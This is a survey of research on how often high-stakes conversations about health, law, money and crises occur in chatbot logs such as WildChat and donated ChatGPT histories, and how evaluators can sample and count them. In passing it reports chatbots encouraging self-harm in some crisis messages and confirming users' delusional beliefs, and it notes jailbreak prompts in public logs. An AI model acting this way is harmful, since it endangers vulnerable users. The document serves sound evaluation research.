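# How Often High-Stakes Conversations Occur in Chatbot Usage Logs, and How to Sample Them for Evaluation

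## What counts as a high-stakes conversation, and how its frequency is expressed

A usage log is a stored record of real conversations between users and a deployed chatbot. The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude keep logs that outsiders rarely see, but researchers have published a few others, including WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Many requests have low stakes, such as rewording an email, solving a homework problem or finding a recipe. Some conversations, however, concern a person's health, safety, money, legal position or sense of reality, and a poor answer can cause irreversible harm.

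Evaluators, who test how models behave before and after release, want to know how common high-stakes conversations are and how well models handle them. Even a small percentage can involve many people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, assume for illustration a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, a category that makes up one in a thousand conversations occurs 100,000 times a day. But such a rate means little unless we know what counts as a case and which unit is used in the denominator.

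### Broad and narrow definitions

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction as high-stakes when the context indicates that a language model's actions or outputs could lead to substantial real-world consequences. Its examples are general-purpose chatbots giving investment or medical advice. Because the definition depends on the possible consequences indicated by the text, a conversation can be high-stakes even if the user is not in distress and the model has done nothing wrong.

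To turn that sentence into labels, the researchers used a judge, meaning a language model prompted to label conversations or grade responses. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate each text from 1 (extremely low-stakes) to 10 (extremely high-stakes), with no criteria beyond the phrase itself, so it had to rely on its prior knowledge. They then discarded every text that scored from 4 to 7. Even on the clearer cases that remained, human annotators sorting texts into high and low agreed with each other only about 78% of the time, and with GPT-4o about 87% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues describe the concept as "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent". One of their examples is a request for a stock price, which is routine unless an AI agent is supplying real-time trading information for a financial technology company. Discarding the middle of the scale is reasonable for training a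 classifier, but someone counting high-stakes conversations in a log has to classify every conversation, and the borderline ones may well outnumber the clear high-stakes ones.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, wrote the criteria out in a yes/no prompt. The judge should answer yes if any of these holds:

- the conversation involves guidance that could significantly affect health, physical safety or survival;
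- it concerns legal status, immigration, criminal liability or regulatory consequences;
- it involves substantial financial risk;
- it relates to security risks, misuse, exploitation or harm;
- it could influence an irreversible or life-altering outcome.

A conversation gets a "no" only if it is clearly low-risk, hypothetical, recreational or informational and has no plausible pathway to significant harm, so doubtful cases lean towards "yes". The prompt also puts a person asking about chest pain in the same category as a person asking for help with fraud, although a good model helps the first and refuses the second. A single failure rate for the category would therefore mix wrongful refusals with wrongful compliance.

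*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats stakes as a property of the task. Its judge assigns one of four tiers (ephemeral, operational, consequential or high-stakes) based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how bad an error would be. The examples for the top tier come from work, such as a regulatory filing or a contract with legal liability. Casual chat and pure question-and-answer get no tier. On this scale, personal health and lifestyle guidance ranks second from the bottom of nine subject areas, below creative writing. The yes/no prompt would rank it much higher.

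The narrowest definitions cover only one kind of emergency. For example, one category in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes only users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This excludes all legal and financial problems and nearly all medical ones.

Suppose a user writes: "I took my blood pressure pill twice this morning by mistake. Should I skip tonight's dose?" Reading that message against the wording of each definition gives these labels:

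| Definition | What the judge has to decide | Label for the pill message |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Could the guidance significantly affect health, legal position, money or safety? | Yes |
| McKenzie and colleagues | How high-stakes is the situation, from 1 to 10? | Uncertain: a score of 8 makes it high-stakes, a 7 removes it from the data |
| Shao and colleagues | How irreversible, visible and damaging is the task? | Not applicable: a question with nothing to produce |
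| OpenAI | Are there explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent? | No |

Small changes to the message can change its labels. If a nurse asked the chatbot to write dosing instructions for a whole ward, the task would rate high on the task-based scale because it would have a product and an audience. If the user added that the second pill was intentional, the suicide category might also apply.

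### A risky situation, a bad response and the harm that follows

A high-stakes conversation can go well. The chatbot may tell the pill-taker to call a pharmacist and list the symptoms that need urgent care. Or it may recommend another double dose, which is a failure, meaning a bad response in a high-stakes situation. A failure doesn't always lead to harm, since the user might ignore the advice or check it with a doctor.

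Definitions written for accident reporting draw only one of these distinctions, the one between actual and potential harm. The OECD explainer *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one in which the system's development or use is potentially harmful. Under these definitions, dangerous advice that the user ignores is a hazard. A dangerous question that the chatbot answers well does not fit easily into either category, so a study of chatbot logs also needs to distinguish the situation from the response.

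Sharma and colleagues measured something close to each stage in 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer site of the AI company Anthropic. About one conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which describes a situation. The judge found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of conversations, which describes a bad response, such as a chatbot confirming a delusional belief. Signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false understanding, appeared in 0.048%.

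The 0.048% figure for actual distortion is not a subset of the 0.076% figure for severe potential, because the judge looked for actual distortion wherever the potential was moderate or severe. Dividing the first by the second therefore doesn't give the share of severe failures that lead to harm. The distortion figures also aren't limited to the vulnerable users. As the researchers point out, the 0.048% is probably too low, because a transcript contains evidence of harm only if the user comes back and mentions it, and someone who acts on bad advice may never do so.

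Evaluators who work from transcripts can therefore count failures more reliably than harms, and they can report two rates. The overall failure rate is the share of all conversations in which the model responds badly, and the conditional failure rate is the share of high-stakes conversations in which it does.

### Users, conversations, messages and turns

Prevalence is the share of a given unit, such as users or messages, that falls in a category, and studies of chatbot use differ in the unit they use. A company may report the share of a week's active users who had at least one qualifying conversation, or the share of conversations or messages that qualify. For failures, the natural unit is often the assistant turn, a single reply from the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports misbehaviour per 100,000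 turns and grades only the final reply in each sampled conversation.

Suppose that in one week 1,000 people each hold ten conversations, each with ten user messages and ten replies. One of these conversations is high-stakes, and two of its user messages reveal the stakes. The prevalence is then 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations and 0.002% of user messages. The largest figure is fifty times the smallest, though all three describe the same event. If the model answers one of the two messages badly, the failure rate is one per 100,000 assistant turns.

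Real figures also vary with the unit. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its figures for suicide risk are even harder to compare because their definitions differ too. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

There is no fixed multiplier for converting one unit into another, because the conversion depends on how much each person uses the chatbot, whether the same few people account for most of the cases, and how long the relevant conversations run. For example, Shao and colleagues found that conversations in their high-stakes tier averaged 12.4 turns, against 6.5 in the ephemeral tier. With lengths like these, an evaluator who samples user turns at random, as Williams and colleagues do, is nearly twice as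 likely to land in a given high-stakes conversation as in a given ephemeral one. The sampled turn may also come from early in the conversation, before the user has revealed the stakes.

Labelling a whole conversation requires a rule for handling multiple topics. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings for chatbot users, the judge assigned one dominant purpose to each complete conversation, using topic categories that earlier researchers had applied to single messages. A long exchange about holiday plans with one question about a drug interaction would be a travel conversation under this rule, but a medical one under a rule that counts any mention.

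Two frequencies can also seem to disagree because they have different denominators. After excluding the 34% of conversations that involved no actionable task, Shao and colleagues put 12% of the rest in their top tier. That is about 8% of all conversations, close to the 7.8% identified by a separate yes/no question about high-stakes tasks.

### One model with two very different averages

Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary conversations and 20% of high-stakes ones, and that 0.1% of conversations are high-stakes. Write *p* for the prevalence of high-stakes conversations, *h* for the conditional failure rate and *r* for the failure rate in ordinary conversations. Then

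overall failure rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *r* = 0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.02%.

A million conversations would then include 1,000 high-stakes ones, with 200 failures, and 999,000 ordinary ones, with 9,990 failures. Suppose an evaluator builds a test set that is half high-stakes and half ordinary, the balance McKenzie and colleagues used to test their classifiers. The same model fails on (20% + 1%) / 2 = 10.5% of that set, only because the mix of conversations is different.

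The two averages also respond to different changes. If a new version halves the failure rate in high-stakes conversations, from 20% to 10%, the usage-weighted rate falls only from 1.02% to 1.01%, which most monitoring would miss, while the rate on the balanced set falls from 10.5% to 5.5%. If the new version instead doubles the failure rate in ordinary conversations, the usage-weighted rate roughly doubles to 2.02%, while the balanced rate rises only from 10.5% to 11%.

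Both averages weight every failure equally, which is hard to defend when some failures waste a minute of a user's time and others put a user in hospital. The OECD explainer treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. In the numbers above, ordinary failures outnumber high-stakes ones by about 50 to 1. If a typical high-stakes failure does more than 50 times the damage of an ordinary one, most of the total damage comes from one conversation in a thousand.

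Evaluations before release usually serve two goals together, which Williams and colleagues distinguish. The first is to estimate how often a model will misbehave in deployment, and the second is to find out how it responds under stress, in situations that have only a very small chance of occurring in real traffic. In the example, the balanced test set's failure rate of 10.5% is wrong for both goals. It is about ten times the 1.02% rate that predicts how often the model will fail in deployment, and only a little over half the 20% rate at which it fails when much is at stake.

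A test set made up entirely of high-stakes conversations yields the 20% error rate only if those conversations resemble the ones users have. OpenAI selects its mental health test cases because they are likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. If the test conversations are representative, an evaluator can report separate error rates for the two halves of a balanced set, 1% for ordinary conversations and 20% for high-stakes ones. Anyone who knows the prevalence of high-stakes conversations can then combine these into the overall rate of 1.02%. The prevalence can't be estimated from the test set, because its maker chose the proportion of high-stakes conversations.

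## What public and donated chat logs contain, and whose conversations are missing

Independent researchers without access to company logs use conversations that users agreed to make public or posted online themselves, and chat histories that users donated to a study. Each source includes some people and subjects and leaves out others.

### How researchers built WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free use of a chatbot in return for the right to publish what was said. They put two chatbots, connected to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demonstrations. Visitors needed no account, but before typing they had to accept an agreement on data collection, use and sharing, and then confirm a second message. The release covers April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024 and contains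 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, a rough count of users. The largest groups were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%). About 53% of the turns are in English, and 59% of the conversations consist of one message and one reply.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations from 210,479 users. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its creators recorded conversations with 25 models on a demonstration page for Vicuna, an open model, and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of different models. People may well use a comparison site to test models with riddles or coding puzzles, and ask about real medical worries elsewhere.

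A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 31, 2025. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, counted 4,743,336 conversations in it from 2,641,054 users, nearly 95% of whom appear only once. Some of the added volume is automated. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, traced huge spikes in the later data to large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation or picking out names in a text. Programs seem to have been using the free chatbot to process data. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Keeping that traffic lowers the measured prevalence of every kind of human problem, because the templated prompts count in the denominator.

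### Who came, who stayed away and what the creators removed

Hicke and Tomlinson had private data from Microsoft Bing Copilot, a mainstream consumer chatbot, so they could compare its users with WildChat's. They sampled Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini label the subject of each conversation in both logs. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat use and 3.5% of Copilot use, programming 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's heaviest users, and Hicke and Tomlinson suspect that the Hugging Face site attracts people who are already proficient with AI. WildChat's larger share of fiction makes emergencies harder to count, because a story in which a character takes an overdose contains many of the same words as a real crisis.

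The consent screen then gives people with a private problem a reason to leave. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems. Their most common reason for turning to a chatbot was reluctance to tell another person, rather than lack of access to care. People who hesitate to tell a friend or a doctor are unlikely to let strangers read the transcript. This suggests that public logs contain too few such conversations, but the survey can't be used to estimate how many are missing.

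Other uses may be more common in WildChat than elsewhere. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust No Bot* that the way WildChat collects its data may encourage people to use it for sensitive or disallowed tasks. A free chatbot that requires no account is a convenient place to write erotica or try to get around a model's rules. The same log can overrepresent sexual fiction and still underrepresent conversations about despair, so the two effects don't cancel out.

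Before publication, Zhao and colleagues ran software that removes names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in ten languages, and they replaced IP addresses with codes. The software missed a lot. Mireshghallah and colleagues still detected personal information in over 70% of the queries they sampled, although their detector also counted the names of organisations and fictional characters. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's creators removed more information after researchers alerted them. Redaction barely affects counts of high-stakes conversations, because a question about chest pain is still recognisable without the patient's name.

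Removing whole conversations does more damage. The non-toxic version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out every conversation flagged as toxic (Ma, Gero and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, 2026). Hicke and Tomlinson's counts imply that they started from about 3.2 million conversations, whereas Karnam and colleagues counted 4.74 million. If the toxicity filter explains the gap, which seems likely, the non-toxic version lacks about a third of the conversations. Zhao and colleagues used two tools to find toxic content, and one of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, has categories for self-harm as well as sexual content. Filtering on its flags would therefore remove some of the conversations that a study of crisis responses needs most.

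Researchers often add exclusions of their own. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a random sample of 100,000 of WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, drawn after removing immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Most of the refusals probably came from invalid input, but removing them also excludes any case where a chatbot failed a frightened user by turning them away in its first reply.

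### What researchers have counted

Moderation flags are the easiest thing to count because software can check every turn. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% of user turns got a flag from both. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool was missing many cases. In a random subset of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's tool flagged 3.08% of user turns.

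These rates are a poor measure of how often high-stakes conversations occur. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, so about 0.7% of all user turns were flagged solely for other reasons. A few users also contribute a large share. The most common jailbreak prompt, a text that people copy from the internet to get around a model's rules, appears 3,903 times, but only 211 users sent it. Toxicity classifiers also miss high-stakes questions that contain nothing toxic, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together.

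Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how often sensitive subjects came up in WildChat. They drew 5,000 English conversations at random, took no more than one from each IP address, and removed very short texts and texts with the same opening. GPT-4 labelled 4.1% of the conversations as involving healthcare. The researchers read 20 positive labels for each subject and found 87% correct on average, but checking only positive labels can't show how many health conversations GPT-4 missed. The category also includes conversations that aren't high-stakes, such as a question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia.

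Sampling only one conversation per IP address changes the result. The most common task in that sample was explaining something. In a second sample of 1,000 conversations without the limit, the most common task was writing stories, which a small number of heavy users requested repeatedly. The 4.1% is therefore the share of health conversations when users are chosen at random and one conversation is chosen from each. The share across all WildChat conversations could be quite different.

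Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, searched both public logs for people seeking health information. They removed non-English and toxic conversations using the logs' own labels, then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to discard any that were not about health or were academic, fictional or explicit. About 37,000 conversations remained. A stricter prompt cut these to 16,000, and removing duplicates and off-topic exchanges left 11,000. The two logs hold roughly 1.26 million English conversations, so 37,000 is about 3% of the total and 11,000 is under 1%. Each filtering step lowered the apparent share of health conversations, but the researchers wanted a clean collection and do not present either count as a measure of prevalence.

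*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) studied 2,122 English conversations from WildChat. A screening model had classified half of them as legal, and the other half were drawn at random from those it had classified as non-legal. Because the researchers chose this mix, the sample can't show how common legal conversations are, but it does show what people ask about. A second, more careful labelling by another model found that 972 conversations sought practical or personal guidance, most often on immigration (14%), criminal law (11%) and intellectual property (11%). It also found legal content in 1,367 conversations, whereas the screening model had classified only about 1,061 as legal. The two models, both from OpenAI, therefore disagreed about at least 300 conversations, so a count of legal questions in WildChat would depend heavily on which model was used.

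There is less evidence on crises. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses chat logs collected from participants, in which researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These rates are conditional on a user sending such a message, so they don't show how common such messages are among ordinary users. They also rest on few cases, since 9.9% of 69 is about seven messages.

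We found no study that labels a random sample of WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M for stakes across health, safety, money and law. Some studies cover a single subject, such as *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, which is cited in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Adding up the rates for single subjects would not give the rate of high-stakes conversations, because a conversation about a workplace injury could count under health, law and money, and most questions in any of these subjects are low-stakes.

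### WildChat next to OpenAI's own figures

Ma and colleagues provide the clearest measure of how far WildChat departs from ordinary use. They took the 37,845 conversations in WildChat-4.8M that came from Australia and sorted them with the categories that OpenAI applies to its own traffic, so the two sets of shares are roughly comparable. Among conversations unrelated to work, the differences are large:

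| Subject | Australian WildChat | OpenAI's global figures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression (chitchat, relationships, personal reflection, role play) | 40.7% | 11.0% |
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and self-care) | 7.7% | 31.3% |

Both rows matter for high-stakes conversations. Self-expression, where many emotional crises would appear, has nearly four times its normal share in this log, while practical guidance, which includes everyday health questions, has only a quarter of its normal share. An evaluator who sampled the log's non-work conversations without reweighting them would see a lot of role play and personal talk but few health questions.

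Work made up 61.1% of the Australian conversations in WildChat, against 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures. Part of this gap could be a national difference, but WildChat's work share also exceeded OpenAI's figure in other countries. When Ma and colleagues labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of several other countries, the work share ranged from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China.

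The self-expression figure also depends on the date. The category made up less than 10% of Australian conversations for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people used the chatbot for more purposes as they became familiar with it, but the rise happened in the same period as the automated traffic that Hicke and Tomlinson found. Greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns, about what one would expect from a program or a visitor testing whether the service responds. Some of the 40.7% may therefore involve no personal expression.

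Weighting can correct a chat log's mix of subjects if someone has published the true mix, but conversations that nobody was willing to have on a public site will still be missing.

### Conversations that users shared by link

ChatGPT and its competitors let users create a public web address for a conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) searched web archives for these addresses and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. These users were on the ordinary product and did not know that researchers would read their conversations. The conversations average 4.6 turns, compared with 2.5 in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns, half of WildChat's rate.

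*sharetrawl* (2026), a dataset that extends ShareChat and grows every week, held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026. More than 100,000 of them date from 2026, so it covers models too recent for WildChat-4.8M. A cheap model first scored the conversations, then Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, assigned harm categories to those that scored high enough. Of the 243,997 conversations with scores, 6.15% received a harm flag. Self-harm appears in 783 conversations (0.32%) and cyber misuse in 483 (0.20%). The cyber misuse figure is the closest thing to a public count of security conversations.

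These labels are for harmful content, so they don't cover people who ask an innocent question after someone has broken into their account. The overall rate also depends on which platforms' links are easiest to find. The rate is 10.4% for Grok, which supplies a third of the conversations, and 4.1% for ChatGPT. With ShareChat's mix of platforms, where Grok supplies a tenth, the overall rate would be about 4.5%.

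Shared conversations are a heavily selected sample. According to the dataset's documentation, people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", which usually excludes a frightened question about a lump. Some shared conversations are still private in content. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) analysed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and found private information in 8.1%. Most of it was places, names and other identifying details, and only 3.6% of the disclosures concerned health. The researchers regard 8.1% as a lower bound for chatbot use in general, because users had considered these conversations fit to share. The public backlash when the links appeared in search engines suggests that many users had not understood how widely they were sharing them.

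### Histories that users donated

Donated histories don't depend on a special website or on users choosing single conversations to share. A user asks OpenAI for a copy of their history, as European data protection law entitles them to do, and gives it to researchers. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to do this and obtained 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The donors had been using ChatGPT for their own purposes, mostly long before anyone asked for the data. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 for WildChat's most persistent users, whom the researchers selected by the same activity rules.

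The subjects differ as well. GPT-4o described the topic of each conversation, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by similarity. Health was the most common topic at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%, and mental health was fourth at 5.7%. In a sample of opening questions that the researchers read, those about health ranged from skin care to medication doses and possible diagnoses. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o's topics matched the human ones in 70% of the 50 conversations checked.

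For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected a larger set of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used software to group each country's conversations by similarity, without fixed categories. Health and wellness was the largest group in India and Brazil and one of the five largest in Pakistan. In Brazil, a separate group of emotional and self-reflective conversations made up another 5.5%.

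| Log | Sample | Method | Health share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Mireshghallah and colleagues) | 5,000 English conversations, one per IP address | GPT-4 labels, several allowed per conversation | 4.1% |
| Donated histories, US and Europe (Karnam and colleagues) | About 135,000 conversations, 300 donors | GPT-4o topic descriptions, then grouping | 10.1% |
| Donated histories, India (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | 88,958 conversations, 557 donors | Automatic grouping | 8.0% in the largest group, 10.1% for the whole theme |
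| Donated histories, Brazil (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | 40,067 conversations, 246 donors | Automatic grouping | 9.2% in the largest group, 17.3% for the whole theme |

The methods differ too much for exact ratios, but every figure from donated logs is about twice WildChat's or more. WildChat's label was also broader, since it could apply to conversations where health wasn't the main topic. WildChat therefore probably understates how often people ask chatbots about health.

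Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also show how a conversation's subject label can miss what is at stake. One of them read 100 conversations per country in which users mainly expressed themselves. Very few were just expressions of feeling, and nearly all contained a request that depended on what the user had disclosed. One person listed symptoms and asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another asked what to do after paying a huge sum to an online seller who had stopped replying. Labeling that conversation "self-expression" would hide the user's financial emergency.

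Donated histories also leave some people out. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes occasional users. Both studies recruited donors from websites that pay people for small online tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe their donors as young, digitally literate and two-thirds male, and say the results describe this group, not the populations of the four countries. People whose histories include conversations about suicidal thoughts or a possible crime can decline to donate, or may delete those conversations first.

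The number of people is small too, however many conversations they supply. In the data of Karnam and colleagues the average donor contributed 461 conversations, with a standard deviation of 531, so a few heavy users have great influence on any percentage. The usual correction for unequal contributions divides the number of people by one plus the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean:

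300 / (1 + (531 / 461)²) ≈ 129.

For a habit that varies mainly from person to person, the dataset is about as informative as one from 129 equally active users. That is enough to show that health is a common subject, but not to measure how often a rare crisis occurs. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 300 donors would include an average of about 0.2 such people in any given week, even if they donated as readily as everyone else.

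### What opening messages leave out

Researchers often shorten conversations to save money or to fit a model's input limit, and many keep only the beginning. Mollaeefar and colleagues examined the longest 2% of their shared conversations, those with more than about 15,000 characters of user text, and found private disclosures in 407 of them. They then divided each conversation into four equal parts by number of user messages. The last quarter contained 60.0% of the 1,182 disclosures and the first quarter only 12.6%. Keeping only the first quarter of these conversations would therefore remove about seven in eight disclosures.

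The finding covers a small and unusual group of 407 conversations. They average nearly three disclosures each, so a few users who pasted in a long document near the end could account for much of the pattern. Most of the disclosures were names or places, which don't necessarily indicate high stakes. The researchers suggest that users may grow more trusting as a conversation goes on, or may reach the specific details of a problem later than the background.

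Mohseni and Spanakis found the same pattern, though milder, in shorter conversations, which typically had only two user messages. In 31.4% of the conversations that sought legal guidance, the request came after the opening message, so an evaluator who read only opening messages would miss it. A model identified where each request appeared, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

Opening messages can still help find such conversations. Mohseni and Spanakis trained small classifiers to predict whether a conversation seeks guidance at any point. The classifiers were right 80% to 83% of the time given only the first message, and 83% to 86% given every user message. People apparently hint at their problem before they ask about it. Searching only the opening messages may therefore be enough to decide which conversations to keep, but testing how a model handles the problem requires the text up to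 the point where the user explains it.

Shortening conversations loses more information in some logs than in others. In WildChat, 59% of conversations end after one exchange, so there is often nothing to cut. Donated conversations average six exchanges, so a cutoff that seemed harmless on WildChat could remove much of what makes them high-stakes.

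## How privacy-preserving clustering summarises private logs, and why rare conversations drop out

Companies' private logs contain many conversations that public collections lack, from people who never agreed to publish what they typed. The conversations include medical histories and business plans, so a company can't give the logs to outsiders and has good reason to stop most of its own staff from reading them. Several companies now have a language model read the logs, and they show analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the design and tests of Anthropic's Clio, the best-documented of these systems. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun using it to run studies for outside researchers (Anthropic, 2026).

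### From a million conversations to a list of topics

A Clio run has eight steps:

1. The analyst draws a random sample. For their overview of how people use Claude.ai, Tamkin and colleagues took a million conversations from eight days in October 2024.
2. A small model reads each conversation and extracts its attributes. Some are plain values, such as the language or the number of turns. Others are answers to a question, such as what the user wants overall, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details.
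3. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, or clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of *k* centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats.
5. A larger model reads 50 summaries from inside each group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
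6. The software discards every group that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
7. A model audits the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
8. A model arranges the remaining groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that runs from broad headings to specific tasks.

The analyst sees each cluster's title, description and size, but no conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so large samples are affordable.

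### What the 94% accuracy figure measures

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. Claude wrote 19,476 of them in 15 languages, across 20 broad categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write or describe such material, and part to overlapping categories.

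This test provides little evidence about rare topics, because none of the 20 categories was rare. They averaged 974 conversations each, about 5% of the set. A topic that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear, on average, 0.2 times in the set of 19,476. Misplacing a rare topic would also barely change overall accuracy. If ten of the conversations had belonged to a 21st category and Clio had misplaced all ten, the score would have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points. The model also wrote each synthetic conversation to fit one category, whereas Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Clio places each of those in a single group.

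### How ten conversations in a million disappear

Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 comes from a parent who has just given a child an adult's medicine by mistake. A sample of a million will contain about ten of them. Suppose also that the minimum group size is 50. That is a realistic figure: Google researchers used it for a study of image generation, as Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses …?*

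Such conversations can be missing from the sample before clustering begins. Each of the three outside teams in Anthropic's 2026 programme studied about 250,000 conversations. A sample of that size would include 2.5 such conversations on average, and about one sample in twelve would include none.

| Conversations sampled | Expected cases at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of no cases | Chance of at least 50 cases |
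|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Practically zero |
| 1 million | 10 | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 5 million | 50 | Practically zero | About 50% |
| 10 million | 100 | Practically zero | Practically 100% |

The two-sentence summary can then drop the important detail. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, 96% were accurate, and the main error was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which helps an analyst looking for misuse, but it might leave out a medicine that a parent mentions halfway through a conversation about a child's sleep.

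Next, k-means assigns the ten summaries to groups. It positions the group centres to reduce the total squared distance between conversations and their centres, and ten conversations contribute very little to a total over a million. Unless their summaries are unlike anything else in the log, moving a centre closer to them would worsen the fit for many others. They will probably end up in a larger group, perhaps 1,000 conversations about children's medicines. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the method can group "rare, outlier topics" poorly.

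The ten cases of interest are unlikely to affect that group's description. The model that writes it receives 50 of the 1,000 summaries, so there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is included. Even if one is, the prompt calls for a title that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. Tamkin and colleagues also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group don't clearly belong there. In a group of 1,000, that is about 30 conversations, three times the number of cases of interest.

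If the ten summaries are distinctive enough to form their own group, the size threshold removes it. Even a sample of five million would reach the threshold only about half the time, and only if k-means put every case in the same group. A group must also include a minimum number of accounts, and 60 conversations from one person in a long crisis count as only one account. Anthropic also merges some undersized groups, so a rare pattern can remain under a label that covers several unrelated activities.

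Human review can remove more. Before giving results to the outside teams, Anthropic's staff read every group description and redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them. They withheld descriptions of how users got around safeguards, which misuse researchers would particularly want to see.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio "is not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. An evaluator who finds no group about accidental poisoning in Clio's output therefore can't conclude that such conversations are rarer than a given rate, because the output would look the same at several different rates.

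### Counting a category chosen in advance

Clustering helps analysts discover what people talk about. To find out how often people talk about one known thing, an analyst can write a question in advance, such as "Has someone taken a medicine by mistake?", have a model answer yes or no for every conversation, and count the yes answers. Clio can do this too. This gives a single rate, such as ten in a million, and the ten conversations don't have to be similar enough to form a cluster.

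A count of answers to a yes/no question also reveals much less about users than a group description does. A model writes the description after reading users' words, so it can include their details. The analyst writes the question before any model reads the log, so only the total depends on what users said. Companies can therefore publish low rates without describing any group. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, used Clio for the study that put severe reality distortion potential at 0.076% of conversations.

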